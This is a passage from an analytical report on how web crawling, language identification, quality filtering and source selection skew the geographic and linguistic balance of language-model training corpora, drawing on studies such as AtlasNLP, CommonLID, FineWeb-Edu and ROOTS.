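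All the shares so far count pages or documents, but a model learns from tokens. A page can contain one sentence or a whole book, so a language's share of documents can differ greatly from its share of tokens. *FineWeb2* (2025), which introduced the corpus of the same name, reports 64% more documents for Indonesian than for Vietnamese but only 18% more words. Disk space can be even more misleading. Russian and Chinese have similar numbers of words (589 billion and 544 billion), but the Russian text takes up 2.4 times as much space, mainly because the usual encoding needs two bytes for each Cyrillic letter and Chinese words have very few characters.

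### From raw text to research datasets

A language can have plenty of raw text and still lack labelled datasets. Persian has a corpus of 72.9 billion tokens. Mortazavi and colleagues compared the amount of labelled Persian and English data for several tasks, adjusting for each language's share of the web. By that standard, Persian had plenty of sentences labelled for grammar and plenty of news articles with names marked, but too little data for natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

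English is even more dominant among shared datasets than on the web. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, analysed records from Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing datasets and models. Among datasets with a language label, English-only ones made up 57% of the total volume, and multilingual ones that include English made up another 30%. By comparison, English accounts for 42% of Common Crawl's pages and 18% of the world's speakers. The labels cover 7,934 languages, but 96% of those appear only in multilingual datasets, and usually in few of them. Uploaders choose the labels themselves, and only 57,484 of about 554,000 datasets had one.

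### How AtlasNLP counts datasets by country

Language labels can't show which countries the datasets represent. AtlasNLP, the catalogue by Nwatu and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to find out. The team started with 119,963 entries from 1952 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research papers on language technology. About 72,000 had an abstract. The team used a small language model to check whether each title and abstract supported the statement "This paper proposes a dataset", which left 20,277 papers.

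The team removed 905 of these with simple rules and lost another 1,337 to technical failures. They then used GPT-4o-mini to extract each dataset's task, language and countries from the full text of the rest, with page numbers and short quotations as evidence. This produced 18,035 records.

People checked 400 of these records and found recurring errors. Some papers had only reused an existing dataset. In other cases, the model had assigned a country based on where the authors worked, the dataset's language, or a passing mention of the country. The team tightened its rules and had a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, reassess all 18,035 records, which left 13,462. Of these, 12,205 describe a new dataset, and the others extend or combine existing ones.

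The revision removed most of the errors. Checkers had found 187 records with a wrong country, and 177 of these no longer had an explicit country after the revision. The team also compared the result with AtlasNLP-Gold, a separate collection of 1,480 entries that contributors had compiled by hand, and could match 225 records. The AtlasNLP-Gold entries supported 94.7% of the explicit countries that the automatic method had assigned to these records.

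The countries listed in AtlasNLP are therefore usually correct. There is less evidence about what the catalogue omits, because the team didn't measure how many dataset papers its first filter missed. The catalogue also counts a set of 500 sentences and a set of 5 million as one record each, so it measures research activity rather than the volume of data.

### Which countries research datasets represent

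Only 2,447 of the 13,462 records (18.2%) explicitly identify a country that they represent. Including countries that the team inferred from indirect evidence raises the share to 26.0%. The automatic method could not confidently identify a country for the other 74%. These datasets may still come from a particular place, but papers often don't document it clearly enough for such a method to identify it.

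One dataset can represent several countries, so the 2,447 records have 4,421 links to countries. The United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany account for 36.4% of the links and about 40% of the world's people. The imbalance is clearer for individual countries. The United States has 14.3% of the links and about 4% of the population, a representation ratio of more than 3. India has 5.3% of the links and nearly 18% of the population, a ratio of about 0.3.

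The true American share may be higher. English appears in 70.7% of the records that don't list a country, but in only 49.9% of those that do. Researchers who collect English text in the United States may not think to record the country, although the catalogue isn't enough to confirm this.

Of the 197 countries in the catalogue, 39 have no explicit link, and 121 (including those 39) have ten or fewer. Nwatu and colleagues stress that a zero means only that no dataset paper in the ACL Anthology documents the country, so suitable data may still exist. Contributors to their hand-made collection also searched Hugging Face, code repositories and institutional archives, and made a special effort to cover neglected countries. They found datasets that explicitly represent 192 of the 197. A developer who finds no data for a country in the research literature should therefore search other sources too.

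The gaps are larger when datasets are counted by task as well as by country. The team sorted datasets into 30 tasks, such as translation and question answering, and found no dataset for 79.2% of the possible country-task pairs. Adding inferred countries only reduced this to 75.0%. The 39 countries with no explicit links account for a quarter of the empty pairs, but better-documented countries have gaps too. Among countries with at least ten records, the median country had data for 11 of the 30 tasks, and more than half of its records came from its three most common tasks. Belgium's 26 records, for example, cover only seven tasks. The number of datasets about a country is therefore a poor guide to whether a developer can test a particular product there.

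Some of these gaps are not visible from language labels. About 63% of the country links in French-language datasets are to France, Switzerland and Canada, although many French speakers live in Africa. Chinese-language datasets are even more concentrated, with 89.2% of their links to China.

### Who makes the datasets

Many countries depend on institutions abroad for the datasets that represent them. Nwatu and colleagues compared the countries each dataset represents with the countries where its authors' institutions are located. They limited the main comparison to 62 countries with enough records of both kinds. For 39 of these, most of the datasets about the country involved no institution based there. The next table gives some examples.

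| Country | Datasets about the country | Share with a domestic institution among the makers |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 28 | 78.6% |
| China | 364 | 74.7% |
| United States | 620 | 59.7% |
| India | 227 | 53.7% |
| Brazil | 70 | 38.6% |
| Nigeria | 37 | 21.6% |
| Russia | 50 | 14.0% |

Part of this pattern comes from datasets that cover many countries. If a team in one country makes a test for thirty, the test counts as foreign-made for the other twenty-nine. This probably helps explain why, even for the United States, about 40% of the datasets that represent it were made without a domestic institution. The method also classifies a Nigerian researcher at a British university as British, so the makers of a foreign-made dataset may still have local knowledge. Even so, institutions elsewhere often decide which tasks and topics a country's data will cover.

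Countries with more universities tend to have more datasets about them (a correlation of 0.65 on logarithmic scales), and the median number of datasets is much higher for high-income countries than for others. Faisal and colleagues found a similar link between GDP and the names that datasets mention. However, some countries with similar numbers of universities have very different numbers of datasets, so research capacity is only part of the explanation.

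### Whether the balance is improving

Common Crawl's archives have become less dominated by .com and .net over the past decade. The figures for 2026 cover only the first few months.

| Domains | 2015 | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com and .net | 76.5% | 50.2% | 45.0% |
| Europe | 4.7% | 28.0% | 29.7% |
| Asia | 0.8% | 6.6% | 8.9% |
| South America | 0.5% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| North America | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
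| Oceania | 0.9% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Africa | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Most of the change happened before 2019, and much of it probably reflects how Common Crawl collected pages. The European share fell from 22.8% in 2012 to 6.0% in 2013, faster than the web itself could have changed. Brazil's domain fell from 1.4% of pages in 2021 to 0.5% in 2023, then returned to 1.4% in 2024, so a difference between two years is weak evidence of a trend unless it persists.

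Africa's share of all Common Crawl pages more than tripled between 2015 and 2026, but this mostly reflects the decline of .com. Among pages that can be assigned to a continent, Africa's share fell from 2.2% in 2015 to 1.2% in 2019, and was 1.3% in 2026. Asia's share of the same pages rose from 10.3% to 19.7%. The archives have become more diverse, but Africa, which has the lowest share, has not gained relative to the other continents.

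English's share of websites has not declined steadily either. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts it at 55.6% in January 2015, 63.6% in 2022 and 49.4% in 2026. These figures count sites rather than pages, which matters because many sites have pages in several languages. OBDILCI's *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* (2026) estimates that 15% of sites do, with an average of five languages each. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data have always been biased towards English, and has asked speakers of other languages to help broaden its coverage.

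AtlasNLP can't show whether the coverage of research datasets is improving. Nwatu and colleagues avoid comparing periods because their filter may have found a larger proportion of the dataset papers from some years than from others. Hugging Face's download figures give a rough indication of what developers use. Wilson and colleagues found that English-only datasets had 79% of all downloads since the platform began, but 68% in November 2025. The share for multilingual datasets that include English was 12% overall and 20% that month. Developers are using more multilingual data, but datasets without any English still had only about 12% of downloads that month, compared with 9% overall.

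## Where in the making of a dataset does the skew arise?

Before a language model trains on a web page, someone has to write the page, a crawler has to find it and have permission to copy it, a program has to recognise its language, and a quality filter has to accept it. Pages from under-represented places can drop out at every stage, and the losses compound. If pages from one country have an 80% chance of surviving each of four stages and pages from another have a 50% chance, about 41% of the first country's pages remain, compared with 6% of the second's.

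### Who writes online

People who are offline can't publish web pages, so web text under-represents them even before a crawler collects it. About 76% of the world's people use the internet, according to the United Nations agency for digital technologies (ITU, 2026). The figure is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. It is also lower in rural areas (63%) than in cities (82%), and lower for women (74%) than for men (79%).

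Access explains only a small part of the gap between languages. If it were the only cause, a low-income country would have about a third as much text per resident as a high-income one. But Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, had less than a hundredth as many pages per speaker as English in the March 2026 archive that Burkert and colleagues examined.

Many people online write in a language other than their own, as Tagalog speakers often do, or write where crawlers can't copy the text. Facebook, for example, has long blocked Common Crawl. Cost may also limit how much people publish online. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1% of average income, compared with 1.2% worldwide. Running a website also costs more than posting a message.

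### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl finds pages through links on other public pages and through sitemaps, the lists that some sites publish of their own pages, its engineer told a user (Nagel, 2023, in *Mixture of questions*). The crawler is unlikely to find a page that no public page links to if the site has no sitemap. In August 2023 it had a list of 25 billion addresses, but a typical crawl fetches only about 3 billion pages, so Common Crawl has to select which ones to fetch.

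Since 2017 it has relied mainly on harmonic centrality, which Baack, in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, describes as a measure of how close a site is to all the others in the network of links. The score of a site x is

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from site y to site x, and the sum covers every other site. A site that links directly to x adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds ½, and a site with no path to x adds nothing.

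Suppose the web has 10,000 sites. A Rwandan news site is one of 100 local sites that all link to each other, but few outside sites link to the group, so the other 9,900 sites are five links away. Its score is 99 + 9,900/5 = 2,079. A second site also has 99 direct links, but they come from well-known sites, so the other 9,900 are only two links away. Its score is 99 + 9,900/2 = 5,049. Sites in a community can link to each other heavily and still score low because they are far from the rest of the web.

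The crawler limits how many pages it fetches from each domain based on the domain's rank. In 2022, the limit was 35 million addresses for the top domains and 1,000 for those ranked below 64 million or new to the crawler, according to Nagel (2023), in *Common Crawl*. The crawler also prioritizes new pages and pages it hasn't visited for a while, but about half of the addresses in each crawl have appeared in an earlier one. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) models the archives as a stable core of well-linked pages, which any reasonable crawler would keep finding, and a remainder that changes.

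Crawling sites in order of centrality narrows the range of places in a small crawl. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, simulated crawls that could fetch only a tenth of a large sample of pages. Crawling by centrality reached 223 top-level domains (the last part of an address, such as .rw or .com), compared with 422 in random order. Some of the missing domains may be generic ones such as .shop, so the result doesn't mean that half of all countries disappeared. The gain in quality was small. Depending on the quality classifier used, crawling by centrality collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as random ordering, whereas a crawler given each site's quality in advance would have collected 4 to 8 times as many.

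The real crawl is less extreme than the simulation. In an archive from early 2024, the crawler had fetched nearly all known pages on most sites, so the limits probably excluded few pages from small sites. Common Crawl also notes that its highest-ranked domains tend to be under-represented because it obeys sites' restrictions and tries not to overload their servers. Sparsely linked communities probably lose more pages at the discovery stage, since these figures can't include pages the crawler never found.

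The crawler's technical settings also favour English. Nagel's slides show that it requested pages in American English, so a site with Kinyarwanda and English versions might send the English one. It also ran from a data centre in Virginia, and some sites set the language by the visitor's location. Distance also matters because the crawl favours sites that respond quickly. Fetching 100 kilobytes took about 0.6 seconds from .ca sites, 1.5 seconds from Indonesian and Vietnamese domains, and 1.8 seconds from Chinese ones.

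Simple mistakes can skew a dataset as much as design choices can. According to Common Crawl's *Some 2–Level CCTLDs Excluded*, an error in the crawler's exclusion list kept sites with 23 address endings out of certain crawls from September 2022 to October 2023. The endings included .com.br, .com.mx, .co.za and .co.uk, which many businesses and newspapers in Brazil, Mexico, South Africa and Britain use. The error very probably explains the temporary fall in Brazil's share of pages. A corpus built from the affected crawls would therefore underrepresent the text that Brazilians publish.

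### Publishers that block crawlers

A site can ask crawlers to stay away by naming them in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, but researchers have found that the crawlers of Common Crawl, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta respect these requests. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited websites in late summer 2025 and found that 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler and 10.6% blocked the one OpenAI uses to collect training data.

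About a quarter of the thousand most popular sites blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 13.4% of the top 100,000. The share was 4% among shopping sites, 34.2% among news outlets, and 55.4% among news outlets that the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check considers highly factual. Which outlets block crawlers also affects the balance between independent news and state media in the collected data. Older archives still hold some of the material that newer crawls can't collect. More than a fifth of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of English pages selected for their educational value, came from domains that now block Common Crawl from those same pages.

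Blocking could make a dataset more or less geographically balanced. If most of the blocking sites are large publishers in rich countries, their absence makes those countries less dominant. But a country with few publishers can lose much more from a single block. Where one website supplies most of a country's documents in a language, as Al Ghussin and colleagues found in many cases, a block by that site would keep all of those documents out of new crawls.

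Licensing may add to the imbalance. Some publishers that block other AI crawlers admit OpenAI's because they have an agreement with the company. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's examples, including *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, *Bild* and *Le Monde*, are all American, British, German or French. If developers mostly sign agreements with publishers like these, they will regain access to text from countries that are already well represented in datasets.

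### Recognising the language

After a crawler copies a page, developers use a language-identification program to decide which corpus it belongs in. These programs typically compare the sequences of letters in a text with those in labelled samples of each language. For many smaller languages, most of the samples come from the Bible and other religious texts. Such samples contain little modern slang and few product names, so a program trained on them may fail to recognise everyday writing in the same language.

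*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used language-identification programs on real web text. More than eighty volunteers, mostly language-technology researchers, marked passages in languages they knew. The resulting test has 373,230 lines in 109 languages. The table shows each program's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. Every language counts equally, and a program scores 0 on any language it can't identify.

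| Program | Languages covered (of 109) | Score on those languages | Score on all 109 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96 | 68.6 | 60.4 |
| CLD2 | 68 | 79.3 | 49.5 |
| fastText | 74 | 72.6 | 49.3 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 76 | 68.0 | 47.4 |
| FUN-LangID | 86 | 57.8 | 46.4 |
| Franc | 70 | 61.3 | 39.3 |
| CLD3 | 55 | 66.2 | 34.3 |
| AfroLID | 23 | 43.5 | 9.2 |

GlotLID scored 94.2 on FLORES+, an established test made of clean, professionally translated sentences. The two tests cover different languages, but the gap suggests that scores on clean text overstate how well these programs perform on the web. CLD2, which Common Crawl uses for its own statistics, was the most accurate on the languages it covers, but it can't identify 41 of the 109.

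The scores may exaggerate the problem because the test uses single lines, and the language of a whole page is usually easier to identify. However, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing programs to find candidate pages for the volunteers. Text that those programs never recognise was unlikely to enter the test, so performance on the rarest languages could be worse than the scores in the table.

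Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a post announcing a test for language identification programs, gives examples of their mistakes. One program labelled an English reference to an article about the names of Nigeria's 36 states as Dagbani, a language of Ghana. A French blogger's greeting, written in alternating capital and small letters, was labelled as not being language. The first error damages two corpora, because the English one loses a reference to Nigeria and the Dagbani one gains a line of English.

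A language identification program that is good enough for French can be useless for a language with very little text, because even a very low error rate can fill the corpus with pages in other languages. Kinyarwanda has about 0.003% of Common Crawl's pages, or 30,000 in every billion. Suppose a program finds all of them but also labels 0.02% of the other pages as Kinyarwanda, which was GlotLID's average false positive rate for African languages across several tests combined. It would add about 200,000 wrong pages, so 87% of the "Kinyarwanda" corpus would be in other languages. The actual proportion depends on how many pages resemble Kinyarwanda.

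In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2022) audited samples from 205 single-language collections in five large multilingual datasets. At least 15 collections had no usable text, and in many others fewer than half of the sentences were acceptable. Low-resource languages had the worst problems. Developers who counted documents would have thought they had data for languages with almost no usable text.

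General-purpose language models can't easily replace these programs. On a smaller version of the combined tests, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found that GPT-5 nearly matched GlotLID on 76 widely supported languages (91.8 against 93.5), but scored only 66.6 on African languages, against GlotLID's 90.6. Stronger models have since come out and may do better, but running one on billions of pages would cost far more than running GlotLID.

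### Machine-translated pages

A web page may not have been written by a speaker of the language it is in. Website owners can translate one English page into dozens of languages at almost no cost, and a language-identification program will classify each translation as the target language because it contains that language's words. Common Crawl does not label these pages as translations.

In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) looked for machine translations by matching sentences that had the same meaning in different languages. Sentences found in many languages tended to be poorer translations than those found in only two, which suggests that machines had produced them. These translations made up a large part of all the web text in the lower-resource languages studied. The pattern was consistent with website owners translating low-quality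 English pages in bulk, perhaps to earn money from advertising.

Machine translation makes the language imbalance look smaller than it is. A page about American car insurance translated into Kinyarwanda adds to the Kinyarwanda total but contains nothing about Rwanda, and its Kinyarwanda may be unnatural. The problem also exists in English. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that the largest single source in C4, a popular English corpus that Google made from Common Crawl, was Google's patent site. Some of the patents were machine translations of documents from countries such as Japan, so they added foreign subject matter to the corpus but not the English that people in those countries write.

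Removing translations from a low-resource corpus could leave very little text, and some developers now use translations deliberately. Common Crawl's (2026) account of a research conference describes SynRank, a filter that learns from translated text which pages to keep in six low-resource languages. This may be a good way to reject spam and mislabelled text, but it could favour pages that read like translations over pages by native writers.

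### Quality filters

Early quality filters often used simple rules to decide which pages to discard. To make C4, for example, Google's researchers removed every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues ran a dialect classifier on the pages and found that the list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White American English. The list also removed harmless pages about gay and lesbian people, because some of the listed words have ordinary uses.

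Other filters are classifiers trained to find pages that resemble a set of documents the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia articles. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI described for GPT-3, which treated Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit as good. They applied it to articles from high-school newspapers across the United States. Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas were more likely to pass. Since all of the articles were student journalism from one country, the result is strong evidence that such a filter can rank writers by social background, but it doesn't show how large the effect is between countries.

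*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million web pages on which website owners around the world describe themselves, extracted details such as their occupations and locations, and ran the pages through ten filters. Some quality filters acted mainly as topic filters. Programs meant to keep English pages could also overlook English from some parts of the world, so a language filter can remove regional varieties before quality filtering begins.

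FineWeb-Edu uses a more recent method. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) used the language model Llama 3 to score pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching at primary and grade school. It then trained a much smaller model to imitate those scores and kept the pages that scored at least 3, less than a tenth of the text in FineWeb. A forum thread about a local bus service would score low wherever it came from. But such pages may be most of what exists in places with few textbooks or encyclopaedia articles online, so this rule would remove a larger share of the text from those places.

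The scores also depend on style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. About 6% of the pages failed the filter in their original form but passed after rewriting, which is a lot for a filter that normally accepts less than a tenth of the text. Rewriting also changed the decisions of two similar Nvidia filters on about 5% and 7% of the pages. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

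They traced part of the problem to the language model that produced the original scores. On 100 pages, chosen mainly because rewriting had changed their scores a lot, human raters using the same instructions gave scores 0.77 points lower on average. The experiment did not compare writers from different countries, but it suggests that a page with useful local information could fail because its author writes as people talk or follows a different tradition of explanation.

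Quality filters differ in which websites they rate highly. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the FineWeb-Edu filter with one called DCLM, which favours informative answers and explanations. It listed the thousand web domains with the most high-quality pages according to each filter, and only 368 domains were on both lists. By choosing a filter, a developer therefore also chooses sources, even without looking at the list of websites.

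Filters trained on English are even less dependable in other languages. Ostendorff applied several to a multilingual sample from Common Crawl. DCLM gave the typical non-English site a score of 0.29 and the typical English site only 0.0005, while one of Nvidia's filters scored English sites higher (0.49 against 0.37). These gaps are unlikely to both reflect real differences in quality. If a developer used one cut-off for all languages, DCLM would favour non-English pages and the Nvidia filter English ones, for reasons that have little to do with the text.

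Quality scores could also influence which pages a crawler collects. Ostendorff simulated a crawler that sampled three pages from each site, then fetched more from the sites with high scores. It collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as a crawler that treated every site equally. Ostendorff warns that this method could reduce the coverage of languages and regions that the classifiers score poorly. That loss would be harder to correct than one caused by filtering, because developers who disagree with a filter today can return to the raw archive, which wouldn't contain pages that the crawler never fetched.

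### The case for filtering

Raw web crawls contain menus, error messages, duplicate passages and spam. According to Nagel's slides, a single network of spam sites supplied 56 million pages in October 2017, or 1.5% of that month's crawl. Filtering can help under-represented languages in particular, because the same amount of unwanted text makes up a larger share of a small corpus. In the Kinyarwanda example, a filter that removed most of the 200,000 wrong pages would make the corpus far more useful, even if it also removed some real ones.

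Filtering for educational value has also improved test results. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite a finding by FineWeb-Edu's makers that models trained on the dataset beat those trained on other open web datasets on several tests of knowledge and reasoning. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz accept that such filters have helped produce better models. A developer with a fixed computing budget has to leave out most of the web anyway, and choosing pages at random would waste much of it on text that teaches a model little.

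Some of the improvement may be misleading. According to Common Crawl's conference account, the Gaperon project found that quality filters based on neural networks tend to rank text from the tests themselves among the best pages. If copies of test questions are on the web, a filter may therefore increase their share of the training data. A model can then score higher partly because it has seen the questions.

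Even a real improvement in test scores justifies filtering only for the abilities that the tests measure. MMLU, one of the tests on which FineWeb-Edu's models did well, consists of English multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. A filter could remove most of the pages about daily life in Rwanda without lowering the MMLU score. Removing spam and mislabelled text is a good reason to filter, but a developer can do that without ranking the remaining pages by how closely they resemble school material. To justify the ranking for users in a particular country, a developer would need tests that cover that country and a count of how many of the country's pages the filter removes.

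## How can sources be chosen to make a dataset more balanced?

Collecting more of the web does not by itself make a corpus more balanced. Dunn enlarged the corpus described in *Mapping Languages* from about 16 billion to 423 billion words. The text from Sub-Saharan Africa grew fourteenfold, but its share of the corpus fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. Western Europe's share rose from 14.5% to 33.6%, though the region has 5.7% of the world's people.

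A developer who wants a different balance can remove text from over-represented places, find new sources for under-represented ones, or train on the scarce text more than once. Removing text discards usable data, and finding new sources requires people who know the language and the place. Repeating text is easy but adds no new information to the dataset.

### Country quotas

A quota sets how much of a corpus each country should supply. In *Geographically-Balanced Gigaword Corpora for 50 Language Varieties*, Dunn and Adams (2020) applied quotas to the 423-billion-word corpus to make GeoWAC, a family of 50 smaller corpora in 48 languages. For each language, the procedure has four steps.

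1. Multiply each country's population by the proportion of its people who have internet access.
2. Multiply the result by the language's share of the country's online text. This estimates how many of the country's internet users write in the language.
3. Divide by the total for all countries to get the country's target share.
4. While the corpus is larger than the desired size, find the country whose current share most exceeds its target and remove 1,000 words from it. Never cut a country below a million words.

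Suppose a developer wants a billion words in a language that people use in three countries.

| Country | Words available | Target share | Words kept | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 million | 20% | 300 million | 30% |
| B | 800 million | 50% | 600 million | 60% |
| C | 100 million | 30% | 100 million | 10% |

Country C ends with a third of its target, because the procedure can only remove text and C had little to begin with. The country with the least text relative to its target limits the size of a perfectly balanced corpus, so to match the targets exactly, the developer would have to shrink the corpus to 333 million words, less than a fifth of what was available.

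Quotas greatly reduced Spain's dominance of the Spanish corpus. Spain supplies 191 million of the 2.05 billion words, or 9.3%, which is close to its share of native speakers. Other countries' shares are harder to explain. Mexico supplies 188 million words and Cuba 190 million, though Cuba has less than a tenth of Mexico's population. Dunn and Adams had more Mexican text available, since they also released a separate corpus of 746 million words from Mexico. In the corpus for traditionally English-speaking countries, Ireland and the United States each supply about a quarter of the words and Australia supplies 0.5%.

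Dunn and Adams attribute the Spanish distribution to the number of Spanish users online in each country, but that can't explain why Mexico and Cuba have equal amounts. The figures look more like the result of capping each large contributor at the same amount than of setting quotas by population. Anyone who uses GeoWAC because it matches populations should check the shares of the countries that matter to them.

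A quota also doesn't correct errors in assigning text to countries. Timor-Leste supplies 66 million words of the Spanish corpus and Liechtenstein 42 million, while Argentina, with about a tenth of all native speakers, isn't among the 17 largest contributors. Few people speak Spanish in Timor-Leste or Liechtenstein, so much of this text probably comes from sites that use .tl and .li for reasons unrelated to geography. Step 2 can't correct these errors because Dunn and Adams took the language shares from the same web corpus, as many countries have no census figures. Spanish pages under .li therefore raise both the estimated number of Spanish users in Liechtenstein and the country's target. Dunn (2024) later tested cleaning methods in *Validating and Exploring Large Geographic Corpora*, including a search for text unlike the rest from the same place, which could remove some of these pages.

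Quotas help least with the languages that have the least text. Dunn and Adams left 24 of the 50 corpora uncut, including those for Arabic, Hindi, Tamil, Urdu and Tagalog, because they had fewer than a billion words. For these languages, GeoWAC records where the text comes from but doesn't change the balance. The targets also depend on internet access figures from a 2011 United Nations publication, although the crawls continued until 2019. Targets would be too low for countries where many people came online in between.

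People write English online in almost every country, so a single quota for English would have left little room for text from the traditionally English-speaking countries. Dunn and Adams therefore built three English corpora. One covers those countries, another covers seven places where English has a long-established role alongside other languages, such as India, Nigeria and Singapore, and the third covers the rest of the world. They then compared word frequencies in each with those in an ordinary English web corpus. The rank correlation was 0.71 for the traditionally English-speaking countries and 0.61 for the second group. The ordinary corpus is thus a poorer match for English from places like India and Nigeria, although differences in how the two projects cleaned their text could explain part of the gap.

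### Catalogues before collection

Another approach is to start by asking people who know a language which sources are worth collecting. BigScience, a research collaboration with more than a thousand participants, did this in 2021 for ROOTS, the corpus it built to train an open language model called BLOOM. McMillan-Major, Alyafeai and colleagues (2022) describe the resulting catalogue of sources in *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources*. They considered data representative if the data covered the dialects of each language and the regions where people use it.

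The team chose 13 groups of languages, including one for programming languages, and built an online form for nominating sources. The form asked where the people who produced the text lived, who owned or managed it, what the licence allowed, and whether it was likely to contain personal information. Participants could nominate a newspaper, a radio station or a library as well as a finished dataset. This option matters in under-represented places, where useful text often exists but nobody has turned it into a dataset. About half of the entries were newspapers, libraries and similar sources rather than finished datasets.

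Between October and December 2021, BigScience then held online sessions of one to six hours for particular regions and languages. It ran the session on African languages with Masakhane, a community of researchers who work on those languages, and the one on Latin American Spanish with the group LatinX in AI. By mid-December, 41 people had contributed and the catalogue had 192 entries. The Spanish sources were more varied than one would expect from a web crawl, with 15 links to Latin America and the Caribbean and 11 to Europe.

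McMillan-Major and colleagues attribute the catalogue's imbalance partly to the contributors' countries and languages. Of the 11 contributors who answered a survey, four lived in Spain, three of them in the Basque Country. Basque, with about 750,000 speakers, had 15 newspapers, websites and other original sources, while Chinese had nine and the whole Niger-Congo family, which includes Swahili, Yoruba and isiZulu, had 11. Most of the participants already belonged to BigScience or a partner organisation. Using volunteers instead of a crawler therefore avoids the bias of the web's links but introduces bias through who is invited. This second bias is easier to correct, because organisers can see who is missing and invite them, but only if they have the time.

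Sources also need more work after they are nominated. Contributors recorded no licence information for 37% of the entries, and those who answered the survey said such details were hard to find.

### What ROOTS still lacked

The catalogue grew to 252 sources, and participants proposed another 456 websites to widen the geographical range of the larger languages. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023) explain in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* how these became training text. They looked for copies of the websites in 18 Common Crawl archives from 2020 and 2021 instead of crawling the sites themselves. Of the 614 sites on the combined list, 48 were missing from the archives. Another 27 were archived only as PDFs or other formats from which the team did not extract text. After removing duplicates and poor text, and then every site with less than two megabytes left, the team had 147 datasets from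 this part of the project.

This shortcut saved a lot of work, but it brought back a bias that the nominations could have avoided. If Common Crawl had never found a local newspaper, that newspaper stayed out of ROOTS even if a reader had nominated it. The two-megabyte minimum would also tend to exclude small community sites.

People chose the sources for 62% of the finished corpus. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a ready-made corpus based on Common Crawl. Laurençon and colleagues added it partly because they were about a third short of the text they needed to make good use of their computing budget. To limit the damage that automatic filters can do, they designed theirs only to remove text that wasn't "written by humans for humans", without ranking the rest, and had fluent speakers set the thresholds for each language.

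ROOTS has 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and 30% of it is in English. The next table compares ROOTS with the Common Crawl archive of March 2026, using sizes from *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that describes the model, and speaker numbers from Burkert and colleagues.

| Language | Text in ROOTS (gigabytes) | ROOTS text per speaker (English = 1) | Common Crawl pages per speaker (English = 1) |
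|---|---|---|---|
| English | 485 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese (simplified characters) | 261 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Spanish | 175 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Arabic | 75 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Tamil | 8.0 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Basque | 2.4 | 9.7 | 2.4 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.008 |

The comparison is rough because one column counts bytes and the other counts pages, and the usual encoding needs two bytes for an Arabic letter and three for a Tamil one. Even after allowing for that, Arabic and Tamil had much larger shares of ROOTS than of the web, while Kinyarwanda's share hardly changed. All the languages of Sub-Saharan Africa together had 0.4 gigabytes, about 0.025% of the corpus, and Basque had ten times as much text as Swahili, which has nearly 100 million speakers. A catalogue can only list text that already exists, and the African sources that Masakhane's members found held little.

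ROOTS also left out some of the world's largest languages. BigScience began with eight widely spoken languages, then expanded Swahili to the Niger-Congo family and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. After that, any group of three or more fluent participants could add a language if they agreed to choose its sources and guide its processing. No group added German, Russian, Turkish, Thai or Korean, which *BLOOM+1* (2022) lists among the languages the model did not support. A little German and Russian got in by accident, inside documents filed under other languages. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) reports that a language-identification program labelled 0.21% of a sample as German and 0.03% as Russian. ROOTS probably contained more German than text in all the African languages BigScience had set out to include.

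The rule about fluent speakers was still sensible. Without it, BigScience could have added dozens of languages from OSCAR and ended up with corpora full of text in the wrong language, like those in the collections that Kreutzer and colleagues audited. But the rule could also exclude a language with 100 million speakers if fewer than three of them volunteered.

### Local publishers

The choice of a single publisher can determine which places a small dataset covers. MasakhaNER, the dataset of African news with labelled names, is a good example because it used similar methods for ten languages but different outlets. Faisal and colleagues linked more than 80% of the names in its Dholuo section to Kenya, but only about 17% of those in its Swahili section to the main Swahili-speaking countries.

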